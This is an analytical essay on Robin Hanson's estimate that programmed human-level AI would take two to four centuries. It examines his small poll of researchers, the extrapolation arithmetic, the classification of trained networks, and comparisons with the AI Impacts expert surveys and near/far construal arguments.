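# How long human-level AI would take to program, and the claim that it needs two to four centuries

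## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can do. Forecasts of its arrival differ by centuries. *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (IEEE Spectrum, 2017) collects predictions from technologists and writers about when computers will be as capable as the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029. The economist Robin Hanson predicted that it would take two to four centuries, unless someone first copies a human brain into a computer.

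Hanson's answer condenses an argument he began on his blog in 2012 and returned to in a 2016 book. He argues that people who program AI have progressed slowly toward human-level ability and would need centuries more to reach it at that pace. He expects software copied from scanned brains to reach it sooner.

Hanson came to this view after working in AI himself. In 1983, as a physics student, he read about dramatic new AI demonstrations, concluded that machines must be close to outthinking people, and quit to work in Silicon Valley. He did AI research until 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA, and later took a doctorate in social science and became an economics professor at George Mason University. He now calls his 1983 conclusion "quite wrong". He writes in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that people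 are bad at judging from them how far off human-level AI is. This is roughly why he prefers an outside view, a forecast from past rates and similar cases, to an estimate based on what the newest system can do.

### The wording

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016) extrapolates from the progress that AI researchers had seen in their own subfields over the previous twenty years. At that rate, he writes, it would take roughly "two to four centuries for half of these AI subfields to reach human level". A subfield is a research speciality such as machine translation or robotic grasping. A broadly capable system probably requires human-level ability in most subfields, so it "probably needs even longer than two to four centuries".

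In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, Hanson explains that researchers typically told him their subfield had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human level in twenty years. Twenty years divided by 0.10 is 200 years, and divided by 0.05 it is 400. This straight-line extrapolation assumes that progress continues at the same rate. Strictly, the total includes the twenty years already spent, so 180 to 380 years remain. Counting from 2016, the typical subfield would reach human level between 2196 and 2396.

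Hanson's original blog post, *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), concluded more vaguely that we probably have "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries". The book narrowed the range to two to four centuries and specified that this is the time until half of the subfields reach human level. The other half would take longer, so a system that needed human-level ability in 80 percent of the subfields would arrive later. If the rest of the argument holds, that range is therefore the minimum for a broadly capable machine, and Hanson gives no figure for how much longer it would take.

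Hanson thinks human-level AI is possible. In the same talk he places it "in the foreseeable future, but not in your lifetime necessarily".

He expects human-level AI to arrive by another route, brain emulation, within perhaps a century, and he told IEEE Spectrum the same. He also allows for a great deal of progress in programmed AI before then. He expects the rest of AI to be "less than halfway to human level abilities" when emulations arrive, which agrees with his arithmetic, since a century at his rates covers between a quarter and a half of the distance. His claim is therefore consistent with a world full of useful AI, in which programmed AI has gone 40 percent of the way and some subfields are well past human ability.

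The third misreading is subtler: "two to four centuries" looks like a forecast with error bars. The two ends of the range reflect the difference between researchers who say 10 percent and researchers who say 5. They aren't the edges of an interval that Hanson thinks has, say, a 90 percent chance of containing the true date. He does state a confidence in the book, but about something else. As *Book Review* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes him, he expects his analysis to inform usefully at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent without that condition. Those percentages are about his picture of a society of emulated brains. (Years later he did give a median date for human-level AI, with "wide uncertainty" around it, but that estimate covers every route.)

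Hanson wrote that if progress continues at its past rate, human-level AI will take two to four centuries to program. Almost no future event could refute that conditional statement alone. If AI reached human level in 2035, it would still be true that the old rate, had it continued, would have taken centuries. But Hanson also uses the figure to argue that emulations will come first, and that argument only works if he expects the rate to hold. In his answer to IEEE Spectrum, he dropped the condition about past rates and just gave a date. It seems fair to judge him on both the measured rate and the expectation that it will continue.

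### Three routes to a machine as smart as a person

In his 2017 TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson describes three ways robots might become as smart as people. Programmers might keep accumulating better software, as they have for seventy years, but he says that at past rates "that may take centuries". Somebody might discover a grand theory of intelligence that makes progress much faster, an idea Hanson says only that he is sceptical of. Or engineers might port the software that already runs in the human brain.

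He explains porting with the example of an old computer whose owner wants to run one of its programs on a new machine. The owner can study the program, guess how it works and write something similar. Or the owner can write an emulator, software that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and then move the program across without understanding it. Programming an AI is like rewriting the program, and brain emulation is like using the emulator, except that the old machine is made of cells.

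The same three possibilities appear in George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, which contains a research proposal Hanson wrote in 2015. He contrasts "a relatively steady accumulation of software tools" with "a more dramatic breakthrough in mind design architecture" and proposes to study the accumulation. He would assume that the costs and values of the software leading up to human-level AI are distributed much like those of ordinary software, and that no single developer is in control.

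Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries assumes that AI is programmed through accumulation. A grand theory would also lead to programmed AI, because people would use the theory to design algorithms. If someone found one next year and built a human-level machine based on it, Hanson would have been wrong about how long programmed AI takes. A good part of his argument therefore depends on his doubt about grand theories, which he expresses in two words in the TED talk.

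### What counts as programmed AI

Hanson calls the slow kind of AI "usual AI". A more descriptive name is "programmed AI", meaning AI that people build by designing algorithms, including statistical and learning algorithms, rather than by copying a particular brain.

A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of one particular human brain that behaves as the original would. It is made by scanning the brain and simulating its cells. Hanson assumes that the people who make ems will hardly understand them. They can copy an em or run it faster, but apart from a limited set of tweaks they can't usefully reorganise it. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who coined the phrase "whole brain emulation" in 2000, stresses in an essay in *The Transhumanist Reader* that an emulation has to run an exact copy of the functions of a mind, unlike the simulations of brain tissue that computational neuroscientists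 run all the time.

"Human level" is the loosest of the terms. In the book, Hanson writes about machines that can do "almost all human jobs". The survey *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked when machines would "collectively" be able to perform almost all economically relevant tasks, which a large collection of specialised systems could do even if none of them were broadly capable. In his answer to IEEE Spectrum, the roboticist Rodney Brooks rewrote the magazine's question so that the machine also had to be recognisably as conscious as a human. Dates for such different achievements can't be compared directly. Hanson's figure is harder still to compare because it concerns human-level ability one subfield at a time.

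The definition of programmed AI matters most for the dispute, and it is best to try it on particular systems.

A rule base is a set of if-then statements that engineers write by hand, for instance to diagnose faults in an engine. It counts as programmed AI however that term is read, because a person decided on every line.

In a statistical model, people choose the form and the data determine the numbers. Hanson readily counts such models as AI. He worked on them himself, and he recalls that when he presented a probability paper at the main international AI conference in 1991, a questioner asked how it could be AI, "since it uses math". His first estimate of 5 to 10 percent was for this area, the probability-related work he knew best. So "programmed" can't mean that a person chose every number.

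Large language models are harder to classify. Such a model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the network predicts human-written text well. People write the training procedure and design the network, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished model translates a sentence or debugs a program. Hanson has described usual AI as AI reached "via hand-coded algorithms including statistics". A language model is a statistical model of text, but what it has learned is hardly hand-coded. In the book he describes AI researchers as trying to "directly and explicitly design and write software" for the functions of the brain, which doesn't sound much like training a network.

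Calling a language model a partial brain emulation seems a stretch, even though it learns human habits of thought from what people have written. Its training text records what many brains produced, but not the signals inside them. Even a model trained only on one person's letters would imitate the letters without copying the brain cells that produced them.

The last hard case is a network whose design borrows from brain anatomy. Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls this neuromorphic AI: it mimics some aspects of how the cortex is organised, but not faithfully enough to be an emulation. Since it copies no particular brain, it falls under programmed AI. Bostrom worries that a push toward emulation may produce neuromorphic AI instead. That possibility is a problem for Hanson's ordering, because brain research could then speed up the kind of AI he expects to be slow. Hanson doubts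 that this research would help much, and compares it to learning to program by inspecting other people's tangled code.

The question that remains is whether trained networks are inside the claim or outside it, and the answer changes what the claim is worth.

If trained networks count as programmed AI, the claim is bold and testable. Language models' progress since 2016 would then count as progress in programmed AI, and a trained network that reached human level in the next few decades would refute Hanson's expectation.

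If trained networks fall outside the claim, nothing that language models do can count against the estimate of two to four centuries. But the estimate then covers only how long human-level AI would take if people wrote it by hand, and is not a forecast of when machines will be able to do human work. It also no longer supports Hanson's book, which needs a long period in which emulated workers are in demand because no other machine can replace them. A trained network could fill those jobs just as well as a hand-written program could.

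The wording allows both readings, but the evidence favours including trained networks. Hanson asked researchers how far their subfields had come, and most of those subfields are named after a task, such as language or grasping, rather than a technique. A respondent in natural language processing would have had no reason to leave out progress that came from learning algorithms. Hanson has also written of people who are so impressed by "recent UAI demos" (his abbreviation for usual AI) that they think this time is different. He wrote this around the time of the book, when most of the demos that impressed people were presumably of trained networks. Later, in his answer for *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he named "LLM-based" AI (LLM for large language model) and emulation-based AI as the two candidates to reach human level first, rather than treating language models as a third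 kind that his argument had never covered. He thought emulation a bit more likely.

### The premises

The argument rests on five premises.

1. Researchers with twenty years in a subfield can judge what share of the distance to human ability it has covered, and the ones Hanson asked gave typical answers. He asked few. AI Impacts, in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), puts the number at about fifteen.

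2. The rate stays constant. Each further percentage point takes as long as the earlier ones did, whatever happens to the money, the computers and the number of people at work on the problem.

3. There is no shortcut. A mind needs most of the abilities that the subfields study, and no single discovery supplies many of them at once. Hanson's word for the opposite possibility is "lumpy" progress, which comes in a few large advances, and according to AI Impacts he thinks AI unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning. If success in one subfield carried the others along with it, the median subfield would be the wrong one to watch. An error in the other direction is possible as well, since some of the subfields that a human-level system needs may not exist yet.

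4. Income is a fair measure of how far machines have come. Human brains still earn more than half of world income, far more than the cost of all computer hardware and software, Hanson argues in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. He expects the share that goes to AI to climb visibly before AI can displace people in general.

5. The computers, scanners and cell models that emulation requires will be ready within about a century, long before programmed AI has covered the rest of the distance. Hanson's ordering depends on this premise, but the two to four centuries do not. If nobody ever manages to emulate a brain, his estimate for programmed AI stays where it was.

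## The poll of researchers behind the two to four centuries

The 5 to 10 percent in Hanson's calculation started as his own guess. In the summer of 2012 he presented a paper on prediction markets at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a conference founded by probability specialists. The demonstration that impressed him most there was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges reviewed 2,247 pairs, each a video and a sentence. They called the sentence true in 601 cases (26.7 percent) and thought it described an important event in only 178 (7.9 percent). Hanson considered this good work on a very hard problem.

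His guess came from the talks, which made him wonder how far AI had come in the past twenty years. He hadn't noticed progress speeding up, and he thought it might even have slowed over thirty years, because the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. A few other people at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed with him. He wrote that surveying senior experts in other areas would be useful, and he did a little of this himself over the next five years, asking researchers he met and adding their answers to the post.

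### What he asked

Hanson asked what share of the distance had been covered in twenty years, and whether progress had noticeably sped up or slowed down. The distance is measured from where the subfield stood twenty years earlier, so someone who answered 5 percent in 2012 meant 5 percent of what was left to do in 1992.

In October 2013 Hanson added the condition that people should assess progress in their field as researchers had understood it twenty years earlier. He explained that one can always look back and define areas that have made great progress, so a poll about those areas would mostly find successes. For example, a researcher who set out in 1993 to make computers understand text might be ranking web pages by 2013. She could call web search her field and report that it is nearly finished, but Hanson's condition requires her to report progress on understanding text instead.

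The condition has a drawback. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post about Hanson's book, grants that some recent changes in AI are fads but counts others as "increased wisdom", and predicts that many of the old subfields will turn out to be dead ends. Slow progress in a dead end is weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

How much this matters depends on what a subfield is. If it is a set of tasks that a human-level machine has to perform, such as vision or language, the median subfield is a sensible one to watch. But a subfield can also be a strategy for building intelligence, and one successful strategy can make the others unnecessary, however little progress those have made. The post's example is genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, and which its author thought neural networks were making obsolete. Hanson's list includes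 both tasks, such as robotic grasping, and subfields closer to strategies, such as knowledge representation (how a program should store information). Bayesian Investor found the answers fairly similar for both kinds, and concluded that it is "somewhat plausible" that the median is informative.

It is also unclear which researchers heard the condition. Hanson wrote it down only after collecting the first six answers, and *AI Timeline Surveys* (AI Impacts, 2015) describes the wording of his long-running, informal poll as "probably not consistent".

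### The answers

The table follows Hanson's post. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) tabulates the same answers, except that it lists Wendy Hall's as 1 percent, where Hanson wrote "less than 1%".

| Year | Person | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few UAI attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
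| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not stated |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not stated |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years ago | Not stated |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Language, search | No figure | Not stated |
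| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not stated |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster, last 2–3 years only |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years ago, now beyond | Not stated |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster, last 5 years |
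| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster, last 5 years only |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Not stated |

Constraint satisfaction means finding values that obey many rules at once, as in drawing up a timetable. Computers were already better at this than people before the twenty years began, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the remaining distance to human level the field covered in that time.

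The answer from Norvig, a research director at Google, is hard to fit into the poll for a different reason. He described uneven progress across related tasks and didn't reduce it to a percentage. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, that answering deeper questions still had far to go, and that search engines had far surpassed people at finding all the pages relevant to a query.

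Without Norvig the table has fifteen rows, which seems to be how AI Impacts got "about fifteen" experts. Kautz appears twice and the first row stands for several people, so the number of experts isn't exactly fifteen. Nine of the fifteen answers are between 5 and 10 percent.

### From shares to centuries

Hanson's division can be done for each answer separately: a share *f* leaves 20/*f* − 20 years to go. For five of the answers, with "under" treated as "exactly":

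| Answer | Whole distance | Still to go | Human level in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardie, 20% in 2013 | 100 years | 80 years | 2093 |
| Shanahan, 10% in 2012 | 200 years | 180 years | 2192 |
| Mitchell, 5% in 2012 | 400 years | 380 years | 2392 |
| Hall, 1% in 2013 | 2,000 years | 1,980 years | 3993 |
| Husfeldt, 0.5% in 2017 | 4,000 years | 3,980 years | 5997 |

In 2020 AI Impacts ran this calculation on the whole poll and reported a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. As the table shows, a 5 percent answer from 2012 yields exactly this figure: 400 years, less the 20 already spent, less the 8 between 2012 and 2020. Also counting from 2020, Cardie's 20 percent gives 73 years and Hall's 1 percent gives 1,973.

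Putting the fifteen answers in order of date reproduces the median. The two for constraint satisfaction come first, then Cardie's, for 2093, and the three 10 percent answers, in the 2190s. The UAI group's answer falls between 2192 and 2392, depending on which end of its range one takes. Mitchell's is eighth and is therefore the median. Four more 5 percent answers follow within four years of hers, and the last three are around the year 4000 or later.

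The median, Mitchell's answer, is also the earliest of the 5 percent answers, so small changes to the list can move the median out of that group. There is a decent case for leaving out both Meese, who studies human vision, and Boden, who answered for no particular subfield. The median then becomes the UAI group's "5-10%", which gives a date of about 2259 if taken as 7.5 percent, more than 130 years earlier. Counting Norvig as a second vote for Cardie's answer and for Faltings's, since Hanson reports that he agreed with both, has the same effect. These changes would alter the figure of 372 years but stay within Hanson's range, since even 2259 is more than two centuries after he started asking.

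A small error in a low answer changes the total a great deal. Lowering a 5 percent answer to 4 adds a century, while raising it to 6 removes 67 years. Raising a 20 percent answer to 21 removes less than five years. Nobody can measure such distances to within a percentage point, and the respondents didn't claim to. Every individual figure in the table is 0.5, 1, 5, 10 or 20. A researcher who feels that there has been some progress but not much will probably say either 5 or 10, and the total is two hundred years longer with 5 than with 10.

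The median avoids having to choose between averaging the percentages and averaging the years they imply, which give different results. For example, answers of 2 and 8 percent average 5 percent, which implies 400 years, but separately they imply 1,000 and 250 years, which average 625. The three researchers who said 1 percent or less would also dominate an average of the years.

Errors of judgement can explain only so much, though. For progress at a constant rate to reach human level by 2050, someone answering in 2012 would have had to report about 34 percent. The typical answer of 5 percent would then be too low by a factor of seven, and an answer of 10 percent by a factor of three and a half. It seems more likely that a forecast of 2050 differs from a poll answer of 5 percent because the forecaster expects progress to speed up.

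### Who answered

Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, looked for surveys whose participants had been chosen by some objective criterion. He gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as one example of a group that hadn't been chosen that way. Hanson asked them at conferences and closed workshops, and in one case after giving a talk. Hanson doesn't report how many people declined to give a figure.

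This doesn't show which way the sample errs. Shanahan answered at a conference on artificial general intelligence. AI Impacts notes that such events attract people who work on the goal and tend to be optimistic about it, yet he said only 10 percent. More worryingly, Hanson may have influenced the answers. Katja Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, observes that his method is conversational and that the answers agree with his own view, and she wonders whether he "inspires modesty or agreement" in his audience. He had published his guess of 5 to 10 percent before he asked anyone outside UAI. But Cardie, Hall, Dollar and Husfeldt all gave figures well outside that range, so any pressure can't have been very strong. Grace also suggests that such a small sample may by chance have drawn on slow subfields or researchers who are hard to impress.

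In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander complains that Hanson relies on these conversations, the weaker sample, instead of published surveys of hundreds of researchers. Those surveys mostly asked for dates, and the dates given were much earlier than Hanson's timeline implies.

The best reply is that he asked a better question, one about past progress. AI Impacts points out that researchers know more about the past of their own subfield than about the future of AI. Their answers should also be less affected by people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. But respondents still have to estimate what fraction of the way to human-level ability that progress represents, which may add errors of its own. The question can also be put to a better sample. AI Impacts recruited machine learning researchers systematically when it asked them much the same question in 2016.

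### What they took human level to mean

The larger poll, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), also defined its end point, the level at which software would have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". Hanson let each respondent define the end point.

This is probably harmless for robotic grasping, because everyone knows what a hand can do. It is less clear what human level means in big data analysis, where no person could read the data. Meese studies how people see, so the 5 percent progress he reported "in his field" could easily mean progress in understanding human vision rather than progress in machine vision.

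Answers from neighbouring fields differ widely. Faltings and Kautz both said that constraint satisfaction had reached or passed human level twenty years earlier. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said that her field had covered 10 percent of the distance and was slowing down. She may have had a broader field in mind, including the work of deciding what the constraints are. If so, "human level" refers to different achievements in different rows, and ranking them on one scale doesn't mean much. The problem is milder for language. Cardie said 20 percent in 2013 and Kautz said 10 percent in 2016, so their dates for the same field are 103 years apart.

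Progress can also increase estimates of how much work is left. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay on a technology blog, argues that people can see the full size of some problems only after solving part of them. For example, developers of self-driving cars had to get the cars onto real streets before they could learn that people would stop the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

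Suppose researchers believed in 1992 that they had to solve 100 problems to reach human-level AI. They have since solved 30 of them and discovered 500 more. A researcher who says the field has come 5 percent of the way (30 out of 600) is right, given what she knows, although by the standards of 1992 it has come 30 percent. If another 400 problems are still undiscovered, the true share is 3 percent, and even four centuries is too short. To the extent that AI research works this way, Hanson's respondents may have overestimated its progress.

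Researchers can also make the opposite error and report too little progress. The same essay describes people repeatedly redefining AI to exclude whatever computers have just learned to do, and a researcher who does this won't count the solved problems as progress. Hanson's condition about the field as originally conceived should protect against that, provided the researcher heard it and remembers what she thought twenty years ago. I don't see how to tell from the answers which error is larger.

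### Whether progress was speeding up

AI Impacts writes in the summary of its page on the poll that only one respondent, in the slowest-moving subfield, observed acceleration, but the table on the same page lists four: Dollar, Kelley, Kautz (for language) and Legault. AI Impacts published the page in December 2014, when Dollar was the only one reporting acceleration, and apparently added the later answers without revising the summary. Its overview of timeline surveys also still has the old count, one out of six. The 2020 analysis counts four who saw acceleration, three who saw a steady pace, two who saw a slowdown, and six who did not answer or perhaps were not asked.

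The outdated summary matters because "no noticeable acceleration" makes a straight line look reasonable, and four out of nine is a much larger share than one out of six.

The answers about pace also changed over time. All three respondents in 2012 reported a steady pace, while all three who commented on the pace from July 2015 onward saw acceleration. Kelley saw it only in the previous two or three years, and Kautz and Legault in the previous five, which puts its start between 2011 and 2013. The early and late respondents may therefore both have been right. If so, the twenty-year averages that Kelley, Kautz and Legault gave cover mostly slow years, and their fields were moving faster than 5 or 10 percent per twenty years by the time they answered. Nine reports from different fields are very weak evidence for a turning point.

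Even an answer of "no acceleration" may not mean constant speed. Grace suggests that people might use different scales for the two questions. A researcher who is used to seeing performance improve by the same percentage every year may call that steady, although the ground covered each year keeps growing. Suppose a field covers 5 percent of the distance in its first twenty years and twice as much in each twenty-year period as in the one before. A researcher asked after the first twenty years would have answered Hanson's two questions with "5 percent" and "no acceleration". After eighty years the field has covered 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 = 75 percent, and it finishes in less than ninety years, instead of the four hundred it would need at constant speed.

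## What larger surveys say

In 2016, as part of a larger survey, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers nearly the same question Hanson had asked. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and said how many years they had spent in it. They then estimated what share of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time.

AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, dropping those from respondents who said their area was already at human level. It extrapolated the rest the same way as Hanson's poll, but used each respondent's own years in the area instead of Hanson's twenty years. It again counted from 2020.

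| Time in the area | Respondents | Median years left in 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

By the same method, Hanson's poll gives 372 years, ten times the figure for the whole sample. In a February 2020 email, he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Applying that filter to the larger sample closes much of the gap. Some of the rest may come from the choice of subfields, since a survey of machine learning researchers had nobody to answer for knowledge representation or analogical reasoning. But eight people is a very small sample, and one of their answers implies more than a thousand years.

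AI Impacts offers two explanations for why veterans' answers imply so much more time than newcomers'. Most of the progress may be recent, in which case newcomers have seen only the fast years, while veterans' averages include a long slow stretch. Or newcomers may overestimate how much the progress they have seen matters.

The first explanation has some support, because 67 percent of respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating, against 44 percent of those who answered Hanson. But it probably can't account for the whole gap. Someone with five years in an area reaches the newcomers' median of 24 years by answering about 15 percent, and someone with twenty years reaches the veterans' median by answering 12 percent. If those are typical cases, people who had watched for five years and people who had watched for twenty reported about the same share. Recent progress alone could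 explain that only if the fifteen years before 2011 had contributed almost nothing. Another possibility is that people answer "10 or 15 percent" when they mean "some, but not much", whatever the period. In that case the method gives newcomers early dates and veterans late ones more or less automatically.

If the faster pace is real and lasts, even the newcomers' 24 years could be too long, but the veterans' average is the better guide if the pace was a temporary burst.

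### Asking for a date

In most surveys, respondents give a year instead of a share. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is a late posting of a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran around 2012 and 2013, while Hanson was collecting his first answers. The median year respondents gave for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040 overall, and between 2040 and 2050 in each of the four groups surveyed. The mean was 2081, because a few respondents chose dates centuries away and nobody could offset them with a date in the past.

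The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports its fourth edition. In each edition, AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI venues about two events. The first is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second is full automation of labour, which arrives when people could build machines that do any occupation's work better and more cheaply than human workers.

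| Edition | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates for the 2016 survey follow from the estimates of 45 and 122 years in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2022 survey's HLMI date comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart give the 2022 survey's date for full automation, and both dates for the 2023 survey, in their journal article on the 2023 edition. The dates for the newest edition come from a report in the Hungarian financial press, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

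To get these dates, the analysts fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability, average all the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. The result is therefore not the middle respondent's date, and it depends on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and put full automation at 2110 instead of 2116. When he pooled the answers about both events, he got a single median of 2073.

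Every HLMI date in the table is more than a century before 2196, the start of Hanson's range. The dates for full automation are closer, and the one in the 2022 edition is only 32 years before 2196.

*Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey in which some of the people who had answered in 2016 moved their forecast later as a group, from 2062 to 2076 for HLMI. Researchers who were new to the survey in 2019 gave 2060 for machines that could collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. That is an easier target than HLMI, which requires doing every task better and more cheaply, yet the date is about the same as the 2016 forecast for HLMI.

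Survey respondents may also be unrepresentative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. The newest edition may also have the opposite fault. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people replied. The organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws from.

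Even the newest answers from researchers date from December 2024, and opinion has shifted twice since then. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that by October 2025 many experts expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) later than they had a year earlier, and that better coding agents reversed this shift within two months.

### Two questions that should have one answer

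If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so full automation as the survey defines it can't come later than HLMI. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported a forecast for full automation 77 years later than the one for HLMI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the two questions as worded to be logically equivalent. The gap isn't noise, because it has appeared in four editions with thousands of respondents.

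The obvious explanation is that the phrase "full automation" makes people think of unions, regulators and patients who want a human doctor. Those would delay the replacement of workers long after machines could do the work. But the definition covers only whether the machines could be built, so respondents may have answered a different question from the one they were asked.

Another explanation is the order of the questions. Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the question about full automation came at the end of a list of questions about particular occupations. Someone who has just estimated dates for several jobs is likely to think about the hardest job and add some years. The HLMI question doesn't follow such a list.

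Some evidence suggests that thinking about jobs isn't enough by itself to push forecasts as late as 2138. *Forecasting Transformative AI* summarises an earlier survey that was mostly about which occupations were at risk, with one question about HLMI. The survey's two groups of experts gave medians of 2061 and 2065, close to the ordinary HLMI date.

Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had no opinion to report. Many of them had worked on computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about the question in those terms, so they made up an answer on the spot, and small differences in wording changed it. He compares this to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". Even simple questions about AI show the effect. In 2016, experts said 2020 when asked for the year with a 50 percent chance that AI could do a certain image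 classification task, but they said 50 percent when asked for the chance that it could do so by 2026.

The blogger thezvi complains in *AI Impacts Survey* that the two dates are strange if taken literally, because machines would be able to do everything better and more cheaply than people, including AI research, several generations before they could do every job. Grace and her co-authors were also puzzled, and Portfolio reports that they still were in 2026, though they think differences in definition and wording explain part of the gap.

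According to AI Impacts, only some participants got the HLMI question, so the contradiction is mostly a disagreement between groups. That makes it a little less embarrassing, but a change of wording can still move a survey's date for human-level AI by more than half a century.

### Hanson's argument from near and far

Hanson thinks the gap between the two questions supports his own way of asking. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) he grants that researchers will say forty or fifty years if someone asks them how long AI will take. "Question is, should you believe it?" He thinks not, because they give a much later date when the question is about people losing their jobs. (He remembered the difference as about a factor of two. In the 2016 edition it was nearly three.)

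He explains this with construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about things at different distances. In "far" mode they think broadly and abstractly, trust simple theories and neglect messy details, while in "near" mode they look at one particular thing and notice everything that could go wrong. For example, he says people are sure they will have a happy marriage, but they start to see problems when asked whether their current relationship will get through next week, even though a happy marriage is made up of such weeks.

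A question about AI in general puts researchers in far mode. A researcher who has worked on the hard problems of one subfield for twenty years will remember the obstacles that remain when asked how far the subfield has come. Hanson considers her answer a more reliable basis for a projection, but only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay roughly the same.

The 2016 survey included both kinds of question, so its results can test the argument's prediction. The shares researchers reported for their own areas implied a median date of 2056. When AI Impacts asked how many years until there was a 50 percent chance of HLMI, the median answer was 40, which also gives 2056.

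The exact match is partly luck, since other ways of asking about HLMI gave less consistent results. But if concrete questions reliably brought out obstacles that abstract ones hide, the two kinds of question should have produced dates far apart. Respondents with long experience tended to give later dates in that survey. Hanson can reply that near thinking takes twenty years of failure to develop, and that a doctoral student with three years in computer vision still thinks about the field in far mode. That may be right, but his case then rests on the eight veterans and his own fifteen answers.

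Comparing broad and narrow answers gives him a little more support. Answers from respondents who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a median of 32 years from 2020, while answers from those who named something narrower, such as robotics, implied 44. (AI Impacts counts 69 broad and 70 narrow answers, more than the 107 in the sample, so either some answers are in both groups or one of the counts is wrong.) Machine learning as a whole can't reach human level before its parts do, so the broad estimates should be the longer ones. Near and far thinking would explain why they are shorter, but the difference is only 12 years.

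Non-experts also give earlier dates than experts, as Hanson would expect. In the survey of occupations at risk, their median for HLMI was 2039, more than twenty years before the experts'.

The argument also assumes that a researcher who thinks concretely will find obstacles. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) suggests this is changing. Its author recalls that academics used to avoid speculating about the future because earlier overpromising had given the field a bad name. Now, the author writes, it is "very hard to find concrete tasks" that AI researchers feel sure AI won't do soon. This is one academic's impression of colleagues, but if it is accurate, concrete thinking in 2026 no longer leads to the long timelines Hanson drew from it.

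### The record on dated milestones

Concrete judgements are not necessarily more accurate. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also asked when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high school history essay and beating the best human players at Angry Birds. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023.

The 2016 forecasts did well. Six milestones arrived later than the median forecast or were overdue, and six arrived earlier. The history essay milestone arrived in 2023, exactly as forecast. The only outcome outside the experts' 90 percent range was that AI still couldn't beat the best people at Angry Birds.

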